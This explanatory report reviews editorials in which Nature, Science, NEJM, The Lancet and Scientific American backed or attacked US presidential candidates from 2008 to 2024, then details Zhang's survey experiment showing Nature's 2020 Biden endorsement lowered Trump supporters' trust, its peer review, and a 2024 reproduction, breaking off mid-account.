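# Scientific journals' endorsements of presidential candidates and their effect on public trust

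## What the journals said about presidential candidates, 2008 to 2024

Since 2008, several leading science and medical journals have published editorials that favour a candidate for US president or ask voters to remove the incumbent. Do such editorials make supporters of the other candidate trust the journal less, and do they achieve enough to justify any loss of trust? The answer also matters in AI safety, the research and policy work meant to prevent serious harm from AI systems, because people in that field face a similar choice as AI becomes a partisan issue.

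Most of the record comes from six publications. *Nature* (British) and *Science* (American) are the best-known general research journals. The *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM) and *The Lancet* are leading medical journals, and *The Lancet Oncology* is a cancer journal with its own editors. *Scientific American* is a magazine for general readers. Here, an endorsement is an institution's public statement that voters should choose a named candidate. A critical editorial condemns a candidate or government, or urges voters to vote out a government, without naming whom to elect.

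| Publication | Date | Candidate | Kind of editorial |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Nature* | October 2008 | For Barack Obama | Endorsement, in conditional wording |
| *Nature* | October 2012 | Favours Obama over Mitt Romney | Comparison of the two, short of an endorsement |
| *Nature* | 2016 | For Hillary Clinton | Endorsement |
| *The Lancet* | May 2020 | Against Donald Trump | Critical editorial |
| *Science* | September 2020 | Against Trump, by name | Critical editorial |
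| *Scientific American* | September 2020 (October issue) | For Joe Biden | Endorsement |
| *The Lancet Oncology* | October 2020 | For Biden | Endorsement |
| NEJM | October 2020 | Against "our current political leaders" | Critical editorial, no candidate named |
| *Nature* | October 2020 | For Biden | Endorsement |
| *The Lancet* | 30 October 2020 | Against the Trump administration | Critical editorial |
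| *Scientific American* | 2024 (November issue) | For Kamala Harris | Endorsement |
| *Nature* | October 2024 | Against Trump, favours Harris | Critical editorial |

Every entry favours the Democrat or attacks the Republican. Two of the labels, for *Nature* in 2012 and 2024, are open to dispute.

### What an editorial is, and who writes it

An editorial is a short opinion article in which a journal's editors, or one of them, take a position. Editorials do not go through peer review, in which independent experts in the field check a research paper's methods and reasoning and advise the editors on whether to publish it. An editorial on an election therefore expresses the editors' judgement rather than a research finding. The scientists whose papers appear in the same issue have usually had no part in it.

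*Nature* prints its editorials unsigned, as the view of the journal, while *Science* prints them under the writer's name. Holden Thorp, the editor in chief of *Science* in 2020, wrote many of that year's himself. In *Why Nature needs to cover politics now more than ever*, *Nature*'s editors (2020) described how they divide the work: news correspondents report on politics, outside experts comment on it, the research pages carry political science, and the editors use editorials to urge politicians to respect scholarly autonomy. *Scientific American* has no such division because it is entirely journalism.

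Readers do not always separate a journal's editorials from its judgment of research papers. Eric Rubin, NEJM's editor in chief, told *Scientific American* that after the journal's October 2020 editorial, one of its regular reviewers wrote to say he would assess no more submissions because the journal's "political stance" disqualified it from judging papers (*Leading Scientists Urge Voters to Dump Trump*, 2020).

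### *Nature* before 2020

*Nature* cautiously backed Barack Obama in 2008 in an editorial titled "America's choice". The biologist Jonathan Eisen quoted its closing lines in *Nature Endorses Obama for President*. The editors wrote that the journal claimed no standing to instruct voters and had no vote, but "if it did, it would cast its vote for Barack Obama". Although the wording was hypothetical, it made the journal's preference clear, and commentators at the time called it an endorsement.

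*Nature*'s editors set aside pledges to fund particular agencies and compared how the two candidates made decisions, as ScienceBlog's *Nature Magazine endorses Obama (but not because of science policy)* pointed out. In their view, Obama had gathered a wider and abler group of advisers than John McCain, the Republican, and tended to test his opinions against alternatives. They disagreed with him on some things, including subsidies for corn ethanol. In a passage reproduced in the blog post *Nature bites man* (2008), they wrote that McCain sought a narrower range of advice and often made decisions that seemed "capricious or erratic", especially his choice of Sarah Palin as running mate.

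The 2012 editorial is harder to classify. A month before it appeared, *Nature*'s editors had complained that the Obama administration and the Democrats were saying little about global warming and leaving the debate to people who deny it, as Physics Today reported in *Nature looks hopefully at US election-season technopolitics* (2012). In late October the editors still sided with Obama. *Nature and the Occupancy of the White House* (2012), a news item, reprints the editorial's closing paragraphs and its heading, which gives Obama and the Democrats "a clear advantage" on science and the environment. In the closing paragraphs, the editors cited Romney's statement that scientists had reached no consensus on the extent of climate change, the human share of it or its severity, his running mate Paul Ryan's charge that climatologists had used statistical tricks to mislead the public, and the two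 men's promise to make Congress approve every major new regulation. They wrote that Obama had shown strong support for science over four years.

Neither the heading nor those paragraphs contain an appeal to vote for Obama, so *'Science is political'*, an article carried by the Australian museum body CAMD, overstates the wording when it lists the 2012 editorial as an explicit endorsement. That month, 68 Nobel laureates in science made a plainer appeal in an open letter, asking citizens to work for Obama's re-election. Few major news organizations had picked up the letter, according to Physics Today's *Sixty-eight Nobel scientists support Obama, criticize Romney* (2012).

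In 2016 *Nature*'s editors supported Clinton in an editorial titled "Hillary Clinton will make a fine US president". They credited her with a grasp of complex issues that affect the journal's readers, including women's rights, health care and climate change, and with a record of engaging with scientists and academics. They also recalled their 2011 complaint that Republicans in the House of Representatives had approved legislation denying the threat of climate change. The Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, disputed that account in *Dog Bites Man*, arguing that the bill would have cancelled the legal effect of a federal finding on greenhouse gases but took no position on the threat itself. An editorial meant to defend scientific evidence therefore led to an argument about what a bill would do, on which a science journal has no special authority.

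*Nature*'s endorsement of Biden in 2020 was its third, or its fourth if one counts 2012, though people often describe it as its first. The mistake is understandable, because *Scientific American*, *The Lancet Oncology* and NEJM each did something that year that they had never done before. General accounts, such as the one by Medical News Today (2020), described the journals' opposition to Trump as unprecedented without separating *Nature* from the rest. Todd Myers made a similar mistake in 2024 when he wrote, in *Editors of the journal Nature follow the evidence*, that *Nature* had opposed Trump for the second election in a row, when it was the third counting the Clinton editorial.

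### The endorsements of Biden

*Scientific American* moved towards endorsement over several elections. In 2012 its editors graded both candidates' written answers to 14 questions on science, according to the magazine's *Science in an Election Year*. In 2016 they attacked Trump for his claims about climate and vaccines and planned to question the candidates again, but endorsed nobody. They endorsed a candidate in 2020. Laura Helmuth, then editor in chief, said the decision was quick and unanimous.

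*Scientific American*'s editors opened their September 2020 endorsement by stating that the magazine had never backed a presidential candidate in 175 years. Their main charge was that Trump "rejects evidence and science", and most of their examples came from the pandemic, which by then had killed more than 190,000 Americans. According to the editors, Trump had early warnings but produced no national plan for protective equipment, testing or clear guidance. As late as July he opposed $25 billion for testing and contact tracing. He and his vice president flouted local mask rules, even though a University of Washington projection suggested that near-universal masks could save about 66,000 lives by December. He told the public that the disease was like flu after telling the journalist Bob Woodward, on tape, that it was worse.

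The editors then turned to proposed cuts at the federal research and health agencies, weaker pollution rules and Trump's denial of climate change. They listed Biden's plans for a national testing board, a corps of 100,000 public health workers and $2 trillion for clean energy and related work. They also listed some ordinary campaign policies with little connection to science, such as higher pay for child care workers. The editors conceded that much would depend on laws not yet written.

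*The Lancet Oncology* followed on 1 October, also endorsing a candidate for the first time in its 20-year history. Its editorial board preferred Biden because it considered him the only candidate to treat health care as a human right. According to a summary in Cancer Health, his long record on cancer weighed heavily. He had led the Cancer Moonshot, a federal research programme, in 2016 and founded a cancer charity the next year. The board criticized Trump for trying to dismantle the Affordable Care Act, which extends health insurance to millions of poorer Americans, and to cut the National Cancer Institute's budget. It credited him with expanding telemedicine and pledging $500 million for childhood cancer research. This endorsement was the narrowest of the three, because nearly all its reasons fell within the journal's field.

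*Nature*'s endorsement came in mid-October and covered many more subjects. Its editors wrote that no recent president had "so relentlessly attacked and undermined" institutions, including the Department of Justice and the electoral system as well as the scientific agencies. *Lancet blasts Trump's virus 'disaster', urges vote for change* (MacNamara, 2020), a report for the news agency AFP, adds the withdrawals from the Paris climate accord and the Iran nuclear deal, and Trump's attacks on the World Health Organization (WHO) during the pandemic. GMA Network reported that the editors also wanted Biden to reverse measures on immigration and student visas. The Hill, in *Scientific journal 'Nature' endorses Biden* (2020), quoted the editorial as calling Biden "the nation's best hope" of repairing the damage to science and truth, because of his policies and his record in office. A later experiment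 showed this editorial to Trump supporters, who then trusted *Nature* less.

In early September 2020, 81 American Nobel laureates also endorsed Biden in an open letter. They were 26 physicists, 24 chemists and 31 laureates in medicine, according to Physics World's *Nobel laureates endorse Joe Biden for US president* (2020). People who sign such a letter lend it their own reputations, but they don't commit an institution as a journal's editorial does.

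### Condemnation without an endorsement

*The Lancet* published two critical editorials in 2020 but did not endorse Biden. Some accounts say it did, confusing it with *The Lancet Oncology*. The first editorial, in May, dealt with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency. It described an "inconsistent and incoherent national response" to the pandemic (quoted in Michigan Public, 2020) and argued that only testing, tracing and isolation, run by an effective national agency, would end the emergency. It also said that Americans must put a president in the White House who understands that partisan politics should not guide public health, but that sentence, reproduced by the political site Crooks and Liars (2020), names no candidate. The second editorial, on 30 October, asked the electorate "to embrace change for the better". The advice was fairly clear,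 since there was only one serious opponent on the ballot, but as MacNamara noted, the journal still did not explicitly back Biden.

*Dying in a Leadership Vacuum* (2020), by the editors of the New England Journal of Medicine, called the country's leaders "dangerously incompetent" and urged readers not to let them "keep their jobs", without naming Trump, Biden or either party. The US death rate from Covid-19 was more than double Canada's and almost 50 times Japan's. China had held deaths to a reported 3 per million, against more than 500 per million in the United States. Since the United States had begun with great advantages in manufacturing and biomedical research, the editors looked for the cause in how its leaders had behaved. They criticized late and loosely enforced quarantines, too few tests per infected person, and leaders who had called masks political tools. They also said the government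 had weakened the CDC, excluded the National Institutes of Health from crucial decisions and politicized the Food and Drug Administration. They estimated that bad policy had caused at least tens of thousands of deaths.

Many people read the *New England Journal of Medicine*'s 2020 editorial as an endorsement of Biden. Democracy Now! ran the headline *New England Journal of Medicine Calls on Voters to Vote Against Trump* (2020). The *New York Times* reported that the journal had not explicitly endorsed Biden, although other scientists thought no other inference was possible. According to the *Times* report, which KFF Health News excerpted, 34 editors signed, all of them US citizens, and one editor who is not a citizen did not.

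Reporters disagreed about how rare such a joint signature is. *USA Today*, in the same KFF digest, called the editorial one of only four that all the editors had signed. Laboratory Equipment's *New England Journal of Medicine Takes Unprecedented Political Stance Over COVID-19 ‘Failures’* also gives a total of four. But History News Network's *The New England Journal of Medicine Avoided Politics for 208 Years* mentions four others, which would make this the fifth. EcoWatch's *New England Journal of Medicine Urges Readers to Oust Trump* lists the earlier four: an obituary of a former editor in chief, a statement on access to contraception, one in support of *Roe v. Wade* (the Supreme Court decision that protected abortion), and a comment on rules for informed consent in research. Five is probably right, because that count is backed by a list. The list also shows that the editors had taken sides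 on contested policy before, though they had never taken a position on a presidential election.

In 2020, Thorp published about a dozen editorials in *Science* on the government's handling of the pandemic and of science. The journal's editorials had customarily referred to "the administration" rather than naming the president, but Thorp told *Scientific American* that he dropped this custom when Trump "went into heavy denial on COVID". According to a University of Delaware report of a talk he gave, Thorp moved from polite disagreement to criticism that named nobody, and then to the September editorial.

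That editorial responded to Woodward's recording of a February interview in which Trump said he knew that the virus was deadly and spread through the air. Thorp (2020) wrote in *Trump lied about science* that scientists had assumed the president either skipped his briefings or had aides who shielded him from them. The recording ruled out both explanations. Thorp concluded that Trump had lied to the public about science, that the lies had cost "countless lives", and that this might be the most shameful moment in the history of US science policy, a line that Mother Jones highlighted in *“Science” Editor’s Scathing New Column* (2020). The charge is about Trump's own conduct in office and does not involve Biden.

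In late September 2020, the National Academy of Sciences and the National Academy of Medicine, which advise the US government, issued an even milder joint statement against political interference in the public health agencies. Marcia McNutt, president of the National Academy of Sciences, described it to *Scientific American* as a request not to be political about science.

### The two editorials of 2024

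In 2024, *Scientific American* endorsed a presidential candidate for only the second time in its 179-year history. Its editorial, *Vote for Kamala Harris to Support Science, Health and the Environment*, compares Harris's record with Trump's on health care, reproductive rights, gun safety, the environment and technology. The editors praised the Biden administration's 2023 executive order on AI and predicted that a new Trump administration would undo it. They gave Trump some credit for the rapid development of Covid vaccines and for an order on drug prices.

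The 2024 editorial differs in tone from the 2020 one. *In Rare Step, Esteemed Medical Journal Urges Voters To Oust Trump* (Michigan Public, 2020) reports that Helmuth told NPR the editors had deliberately left parties out of the first endorsement to include all their readers. In 2024 they extended their advice to Congress and local offices, and wrote that "MAGA politicians" who ignore research do not deserve readers' votes. A Trump supporter could take the 2020 editorial as a judgement on one president, but in 2024 the editors also judged the movement that the supporter belongs to.

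*Nature*'s editorial of late October 2024, "The world needs a US president who respects evidence", needs a more careful reading, because both its critics and its admirers tend to treat it as an endorsement of Harris. The editors wrote that Harris had broadly pursued policies in line with the scientific consensus. They praised the administration's climate spending, but noted that oil and gas production had reached a record and that Harris had yet to define the "opportunity economy" she was promising. They wrote that Trump had ignored research, undermined health agencies, and left the WHO, the Paris agreement and the Iran deal, and they warned that a second term would be even more destabilizing.

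Wesley J. Smith of the Discovery Institute, in *“Nature” Editorial Attacks Trump Because He Ignored “Scientific Consensus”* (2024), quoted *Nature*'s 2024 editorial at length and read it as favouring Harris's candidacy. Myers wrote that *Nature* had "endorsed against" Trump. Both men objected to the journal's taking sides, but neither quoted a sentence asking readers to vote for Harris, which would have been their best evidence. After the election, the editors said they had written that the country needs a leader who respects evidence; the blog Why Evolution Is True reproduced their summary in *The journals Science and Nature politicize science over the recent election* (2024). In 2020, by contrast, they wrote that Biden "must be given an opportunity" to restore trust. The 2024 editorial shows a clear preference, but its wording makes it a critical editorial rather than an endorsement.

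### Owners, and the tax rule for charities

Springer Nature, a commercial publisher, owns *Nature* and *Scientific American*. Elsevier, also a commercial publisher, owns *The Lancet* and *The Lancet Oncology*. *Science* belongs to the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), a nonprofit scientific society. NEJM belongs to the Massachusetts Medical Society, a professional association of about 25,000 physicians and medical students.

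This list and the table together suggest that US tax law may explain which publications endorsed candidates. Every outright endorsement came from a journal or magazine with a commercial owner, while the two publications with nonprofit owners published criticism but no endorsement. Organizations exempt from tax under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code, broadly the charities, may not take part in a campaign for or against any candidate for public office, and they can lose their exemption if they do. Commercial publishers have no such exemption, so endorsing a candidate does not carry this risk for them.

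The explanation holds at least in part for *Science*. AAAS is a 501(c)(3) organization, and Thorp (2020) wrote in *Not throwing away our shot* that his predecessors could not make a formal political endorsement because of its nonprofit status. But the rule does not fully explain the wording, because it did not change between the time when *Science* avoided the president's name and the time when Thorp began to use it. The rule also forbids opposing a candidate, so leaving out Biden's name would not have been enough to comply. A charity may still criticize what an official does in office, as Thorp's September editorial did.

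The ban on campaigning by charities does not explain NEJM's wording. NEJM's publisher, the Massachusetts Medical Society, is a nonprofit but not a charity covered by the ban. ProPublica's *Massachusetts Medical Society* classes it with business leagues and chambers of commerce, and Association Insight's *Massachusetts Medical Society* gives its status as 501(c)(6). The wording would not have been a sensible way to comply with the ban anyway, since urging voters not to let the country's leaders keep their jobs opposes a candidate whether or not it names him.

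The editors therefore seem to have left out names on purpose. Rubin told the *New York Times* that NEJM was "not a political organization", and the editors wrote that truth is "neither liberal nor conservative". Rubin also had a divided readership to consider. *Scientific American* reported that academic scientists lean heavily liberal while physicians split about evenly, and Rubin, who had received some vile letters, was not surprised that NEJM's readers were split over the editorial too.

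## The experiment on Nature's endorsement of Joe Biden

The best-known evidence that endorsements can reduce trust in a journal comes from a survey experiment Floyd Jiuyun Zhang ran at Stanford University in the summer of 2021. Zhang told a randomly chosen half of his respondents that *Nature* had endorsed Biden before the 2020 election, and told the other half about the journal's new visual design. Trump supporters who read about the endorsement trusted *Nature* much less than those who read about the design. Opinions of Biden and Trump hardly differed between the two groups.

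*Nature Human Behaviour*, a social science journal from the same publisher as *Nature*, published the study in 2023. Zhang also explained it in plain language in *Scientific Organizations Making Political Endorsements Can Undermine Public Trust in Scientific Expertise*, a post on the publisher's research blog.

Zhang preregistered the experiment by filing his plan with a public registry before he collected any data, so that others could check whether he had chosen his outcomes after seeing the results. His entry of 27 July 2021, *Political Endorsements and Trust in Science during the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Zhang, 2021), listed two primary outcomes, trust in *Nature*'s competence and trust in its impartiality. All other measures, including trust in scientists generally, were secondary. He planned for 4,000 respondents and began the experiment the next day.

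### Who took part

The respondents came from Lucid Theorem, a company that supplies researchers with people from online marketing panels. They agreed to take "a survey about current events" for money. According to the *Reporting Summary*, a form that the journal requires (Zhang, 2023), 221 people did not consent, 1,710 consented but failed an attention check, and 200 passed the check but did not finish. The final sample was 4,260 US adults, who answered between 28 July and 10 August 2021.

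More than a quarter of those who consented failed the attention check. Zhang had hidden an instruction to select "Disagree" in a list of ordinary statements, and had asked respondents to show that they had read a question about their interest in politics by giving two particular answers. Such screening is common, and it makes an effect easier to detect because people who skip a message can't react to it. But those who remain have read more carefully than most people read the news, so the results describe people who took in the message.

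The sample resembled the US adult population in age, gender, race, education and region, but not in politics. Zhang asked respondents whom they would vote for if they could choose again between Biden and Trump. Of the 4,260 respondents, 2,349 would definitely or probably have chosen Biden and 1,536 would have chosen Trump. Zhang excluded the other 375, who wanted someone else, because their answer did not clearly show which of the two they preferred. He had said in advance that he would do this. Biden supporters made up about 60% of the remaining 3,885. This imbalance does not bias the main results, since Zhang calculated the effect separately for each camp, but it would distort a simple average over the whole sample.

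He put the voting question before the message so that the message could not influence who counted as a Trump supporter. Then he randomized respondents within each answer. Half of those who answered "definitely Trump" went to the treatment group, which saw the message about the endorsement, and half went to the control group, which saw the neutral one. He did the same for "probably Trump" and the other answers, so the two groups started out almost identical in politics. At the end, the treatment group had 770 Trump supporters and the control group had 766. If the endorsement had annoyed many Trump supporters into quitting the survey, the treatment group would have had fewer of them.

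### The two messages

The supplement to the January 2022 preprint *Political Endorsements by Scientific Organizations Reduce Trust in Scientific Expertise During COVID-19* (Zhang) reproduces the questionnaire. The treatment message had the heading "Scientific journal Nature endorsed Joe Biden" and gave three of the editors' reasons: that Trump's response to the pandemic had been "disastrous", that Biden would listen to science as Trump had not, and that Biden would therefore handle the pandemic better. A screenshot of the editorial and a link to it appeared below the message.

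The control message had the same layout. It described the new design and logo that *Nature* had unveiled in October 2019, and the editors' hope of communicating research "with style and greater clarity". Both messages ended by describing *Nature* as one of the most cited and most prestigious peer-reviewed journals in the world, so a difference in the groups' later answers can't come from only one group having learned that the journal is important.

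The loss of trust could have come from either the news that *Nature* had endorsed Biden or the harsh criticism of Trump, since the treatment message contained both. Zhang had no group that read only the criticism, so his experiment can't show whether *Nature* would have lost less trust by publishing a critical editorial without an endorsement, as NEJM and *Science* did that autumn.

Some people in the control group may also have heard about the endorsement in 2020. Others may have guessed it from a question Zhang asked everyone before showing either message: how likely it was that *Nature* had officially endorsed a candidate, and which candidate it would have picked. If so, the difference between the groups would understate the effect of learning about the endorsement for the first time.

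### The questions, in order

After the message, respondents went through the following steps.

1. They rated how informed *Nature*'s editors are when they advise on science-related issues facing society, from "extremely informed" to "not informed at all".
2. They stated how much confidence they had in the editorial board to give unbiased opinions on contentious issues, from "a great deal" to "none at all".
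3. They compared the candidates three times: whether Biden would have handled the outbreak of early 2020 better than Trump did, whether Trump would be handling the pandemic better than Biden in 2021, and which of them makes better use of scientific knowledge.
4. They chose whether to receive articles about how well vaccines worked against new Covid variants. They could tick *Nature*, the Mayo Clinic (a large American hospital system), news websites, or nothing. Anyone who ticked nothing was offered the list once more.
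5. They read, in both groups, that according to *Nature*'s editorial board 97% of climate scientists agree that climate change is real and caused by humans. They then gave their own estimate of that share and their own view of the cause.
6. They answered the two trust questions again, this time about US scientists in general.
7. They recalled whether *Nature* had supported a candidate, and what its editors had written about Biden. Researchers call this a manipulation check, because it tests whether a message has registered.

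The order of the questions matters for interpreting the results. Respondents rated *Nature* immediately after the message, when it was freshest in their minds. Before rating scientists in general, they answered questions about politics, Covid and the climate, including two that mentioned *Nature* again.

To compare questions with different answer scales, Zhang converted the answers into standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely answers vary. For each question, he numbered the options, subtracted the average answer and divided by the SD. An effect of −0.5 SD means that the treatment group's average was half an SD below the control group's. As a rough guide, if the SD on a five-option question were one option, a fall of 0.85 SD would move the average answer most of the way from "fairly informed" to "somewhat informed".

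The table gives the difference between the treatment and control groups on each question. The figures on trust in *Nature* come from Zhang's post, and the rest come from the supplement to the Zhang preprint. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference, meaning that chance alone would produce one that large less than 5% of the time.

| Question | Trump supporters (SD) | Biden supporters (SD) |
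|---|---|---|
| *Nature*'s editors are informed | −0.845* | +0.108* |
| *Nature*'s editors are unbiased | −0.633* | +0.045 |
| Biden would have handled early 2020 better | +0.056 | +0.045 |
| Trump would be handling Covid better in 2021 | −0.024 | −0.017 |
| Biden makes better use of science | +0.045 | +0.014 |
| Asked for *Nature*'s Covid article | −0.285* | No clear change |
| At least 90% of climate scientists agree | −0.046 | +0.027 |
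| Humans are changing the climate | −0.023 | +0.015 |
| US scientists are informed | −0.130* | +0.049 |
| US scientists are unbiased | −0.161* | +0.016 |

### Trust in *Nature*

The endorsement caused Trump supporters' trust that *Nature* is informed to fall by 0.845 SD and their trust that it is unbiased to fall by 0.633 SD. These are very large effects for a message that takes half a minute to read. It is a little surprising that trust in the editors' knowledge fell more, since one might expect Trump supporters to see the endorsement as evidence of bias but still think the editors know their science.

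Trump supporters' initial views of *Nature* explain part of this. In the control group, they already rated the journal 0.655 SD lower than Biden supporters did on being unbiased, but only 0.387 SD lower on being informed. Because they thought better of the editors' knowledge than of their neutrality, their rating of that knowledge had more room to fall.

Biden supporters' trust rose only slightly, by 0.108 SD for being informed and 0.045 SD for being unbiased. The second increase is not statistically significant (p = 0.151, so chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about 15% of the time). In the Zhang supplement, adjusting for respondents' other characteristics raises it to 0.061 SD, which is just statistically significant. The losses among Trump supporters are far larger and almost unchanged by the same adjustment, at 0.837 and 0.605 SD on the two measures.

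The message widened the gap between the two camps. On being informed, the gap was 0.387 SD in the control group and 1.34 SD (0.387 + 0.845 + 0.108) in the treatment group, about three and a half times as wide. On being unbiased, it grew from 0.655 to 1.33 SD, about double. Zhang's post gives the same multiples but also describes the message's effect as several times larger than the existing political gap. His figures support this only for being informed. For being unbiased, the increase was about the same size as the existing gap.

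What would happen to *Nature*'s average standing depends on who hears the news. Suppose a population is half Trump supporters and half Biden supporters, everyone in it learns of the endorsement, and everyone reacts as Zhang's respondents did. Average trust that *Nature* is informed then changes by

(−0.845 + 0.108) ÷ 2 = −0.3685,

a fall of about 0.37 SD. The same sum for being unbiased gives a fall of about 0.29 SD. Because the losses are so much larger than the gains, the audience would have to be very one-sided before they cancelled out. If *b* is the share of Biden supporters, the average change in trust that *Nature* is informed is 0.108*b* − 0.845(1 − *b*), which reaches zero when *b* is about 0.89. A journal whose readers were nine-tenths Biden supporters could endorse Biden and come out roughly even with its own readers on this measure, though not with the public. The illustration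 leaves out people who support neither candidate, whom Zhang did not analyse.

The effect was larger among respondents who had not expected *Nature* to endorse anyone. Zhang took this as a sign that people were revising their opinion of the journal in response to new information. A later section compares this with other explanations for the loss of trust.

### Requests for Covid information

Survey ratings have no practical consequence for respondents, who may use them to express annoyance. Zhang therefore added a choice that had some consequence, by offering respondents articles on whether vaccines still worked. Such articles were useful to many people at the time, because the Delta variant was spreading through the United States and Google searches for words such as "variant" and "vaccine" were at a record high.

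In the control group, 37.1% of Trump supporters asked for the *Nature* article. In the treatment group, 22.9% did.

People report this result in two ways. The share of Trump supporters who asked for the article was 37.1% in one group and 22.9% in the other, which is a difference of 14.2 percentage points, or a 38% reduction. The 38% figure makes a stronger impression, but the percentage points show more directly how many people behaved differently, which was about one Trump supporter in seven.

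Biden supporters showed no reliable change. One table in the Zhang supplement shows a rise of 0.053 SD and another shows a fall of 0.048 SD, but neither figure is distinguishable from zero.

Zhang calls the fall among Trump supporters evidence of "revealed preference", the economists' term for what people's choices show about what they value. The result does make it harder to argue that respondents were merely venting. But they were ticking a box minutes after reading about the endorsement, and Zhang did not measure whether anyone read an article. Those who refused *Nature*'s article could still choose the Mayo Clinic or news sites from the same list. The fall shows a loss for *Nature* as a source. Whether it also left Trump supporters less informed about vaccines depends on how many of them turned to the other sources, which the headline figures don't show.

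### Opinions of the candidates, and of climate change

A journal's editors might accept some loss of trust if their endorsement persuaded voters. Zhang looked for persuasion where he thought it most likely. He asked respondents whether Biden was better than Trump at handling Covid and using scientific evidence, the things *Nature* had praised Biden for, rather than whether they liked Biden. He found no significant effect among supporters of either candidate.

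The study was large enough to detect a meaningful effect, so its null result is informative. By the adjusted estimates in the Zhang supplement, Trump supporters in the treatment group rated Biden's likely handling of early 2020 higher by 0.061 SD. The 95% confidence interval, the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, runs from about zero to 0.12 SD. Biden and Trump supporters differed by 1.64 SD on that question, so even an effect at the top of the range would have closed less than a tenth of the gap.

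However, respondents answered nine months after the editorial appeared, when Biden had been in office for half a year. Undecided voters in October 2020 might have been easier to persuade than people recalling a finished election. Zhang also asked respondents to compare the candidates after the message but did not ask again how they would vote, so he measured views that might influence a vote rather than a change in voting itself. Even so, the experiment provides no evidence that the endorsement won votes.

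His post does not mention the climate questions, which also showed no clear effect. Zhang had preregistered them to test whether *Nature* becomes less able to convince people about science when they trust it less. Both groups read the same claim that 97% of climate scientists agree that humans are changing the climate. Trump supporters who knew about the endorsement were about as likely as other Trump supporters to put the share at 90% or more, and to accept that humans are changing the climate. The differences were 0.046 and 0.023 SD, and could easily be due to chance.

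This is mildly good news for *Nature*, since its sharp loss of trust did not make people measurably less willing to accept what it had reported. But every group in Zhang's experiment received the climate message, so the message may have changed almost nobody's opinion, in which case it had no effect for the endorsement to weaken. The figure of 97% was also widely known, and people who have argued about the climate for years may have settled opinions that no journal can change.

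### Trust in scientists in general

The result with the widest implications is that reading about the endorsement lowered Trump supporters' trust in US scientists in general, most of whom have no connection with *Nature*. This is a spillover effect, in which the act of one member or institution changes trust in a whole profession. Trump supporters' trust that US scientists are informed fell by 0.130 standard deviations, and their trust that US scientists are unbiased fell by 0.161. Biden supporters showed no significant change.

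These effects are between a seventh and a quarter as large as the corresponding losses of trust in *Nature*. They are also small compared with the existing gap between Trump and Biden supporters, which one endorsement does not explain. In the control group, Trump supporters rated scientists 0.756 SD lower than Biden supporters did on being informed and 0.937 SD lower on being unbiased.

Zhang also corrected for the number of outcomes tested, since testing many will produce some significant results by chance. Both spillover results remained statistically significant, but the estimates are imprecise. For trust that scientists are informed, the adjusted confidence interval for the decline runs from about 0.02 to 0.22 SD, or from almost no effect to one large enough to concern scientific societies. The survey had also mentioned *Nature* repeatedly, so some respondents may have been thinking of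 its editors when they rated "U.S. scientists". People would associate the two less closely in ordinary life.

### What the reviewers objected to

*Nature Human Behaviour*'s *Peer Review Information* contains the reports of two anonymous reviewers and Zhang's replies. Both reviewers admired the experiment. One called the manuscript one of the two or three most important articles on science communication of the previous five years and asked why it was not appearing in *Nature* itself. The reviewer also said that *Nature*'s leaders should explain how they would make such decisions in future.

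The other reviewer also recommended publication, but thought the conclusion went too far. Zhang had written that electoral endorsements by scientific organizations "reduce public trust in the endorser". The reviewer judged that he had shown that this can happen and that the effect can be large, but not that it happened in the 2020 election, since he ran the study afterwards, or that it will happen the next time a journal endorses someone.

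The objection is sound. Zhang showed everyone in the treatment group a summary of the endorsement, but *Nature*'s actual loss of trust would depend on how many Americans heard about the editorial and how they heard about it. A clip on a partisan news channel might reduce trust more than Zhang's sober summary, or it might reach only people who already distrusted *Nature*.

Zhang accepted the point and rewrote the sentence to say that endorsement by scientific journals "can undermine and polarize" confidence. The title of the manuscript sent to the reviewers was about endorsements by "Scientific Organizations" that "Reduce and Polarize" trust. The revised title changed "Scientific Organizations" to "Scientific Journals" and dropped the verbs, and the published title names only *Nature*. The reviewer had pointed out that nobody had yet tested an endorsement by a scientific society such as AAAS,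 although a similar backlash was likely. Zhang's later post kept the "can" but went back to "Scientific Organizations" in its title, so readers who know the study only from the post may think it covers more than it does.

He made several other changes at the same reviewer's request:

- He deleted a suggestion that the loss of trust would probably last, which he admitted was "a stretch". He had questioned people once, minutes after the message, and could not know whether they felt the same a week later. He called for follow-up surveys.
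- He added that the spillover might not occur with less famous journals. People may treat *Nature* as typical of science because it is so well known.
- He listed as an open question whether the same criticism of Trump would have had the same effect without an endorsement of Biden.
- He took account of an earlier experiment by Kotcher and colleagues (2017), in which scientists who argued for climate policies lost little or no credibility. Zhang suggested that asking people to vote a certain way is a stronger form of advocacy than backing a policy.

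The reviewer also complained that the preregistration contained questions but no hypotheses. Zhang answered that his files were messy, and that three of the four did state hypotheses. Missing hypotheses matter less here than they would for a borderline finding, because the effects on trust in *Nature* are so large that hardly anyone would suspect him of searching through his data until he found an effect.

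The enthusiastic reviewer, who had seen no overclaiming in the first version, agreed with the criticisms after reading the revision and thought they had made the article much stronger.

### The 2024 reproduction

In January 2024 the Institute for Replication, a group that rechecks published research, began a project with *Nature Human Behaviour* to check articles the journal had published from 2023 onwards. The publisher's announcement, *First of its kind initiative launched to explore reproducibility and replication* (2024), distinguishes reproducing a study, which means repeating the analysis with the same data, from replicating it, which means using the same methods on new data. Zhang's article fell within the project's range of dates, and later that year the institute released a report on it by Papadopoulos, Karatzas and Martin (2024), *A Reproduction of "Political Endorsement by Nature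 and Trust in Scientific Expertise"*.

They reproduced Zhang's analysis without surveying new respondents, so they could find mistakes in the calculations or a result that depended on one choice of method, but could not learn whether other people would react the same way. Later experimenters tested this with new samples.

Papadopoulos and colleagues recomputed all of Zhang's results and obtained the same numbers, with a few trivial exceptions. They then estimated the effects with a different statistical method, sorted respondents into supporters of each candidate in a different way, and checked whether the effects differed between demographic groups. All of these tests supported Zhang's findings, with some added nuance.

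Two further tests needed data that Zhang had collected but left out of his public files. On request, he supplied respondents' answers to the manipulation check, which asked them to name the candidate *Nature* had endorsed, and their requests for articles from sources other than *Nature*. The three used these data to reanalyse the experiment with instrumental variables and a causal mediation model.

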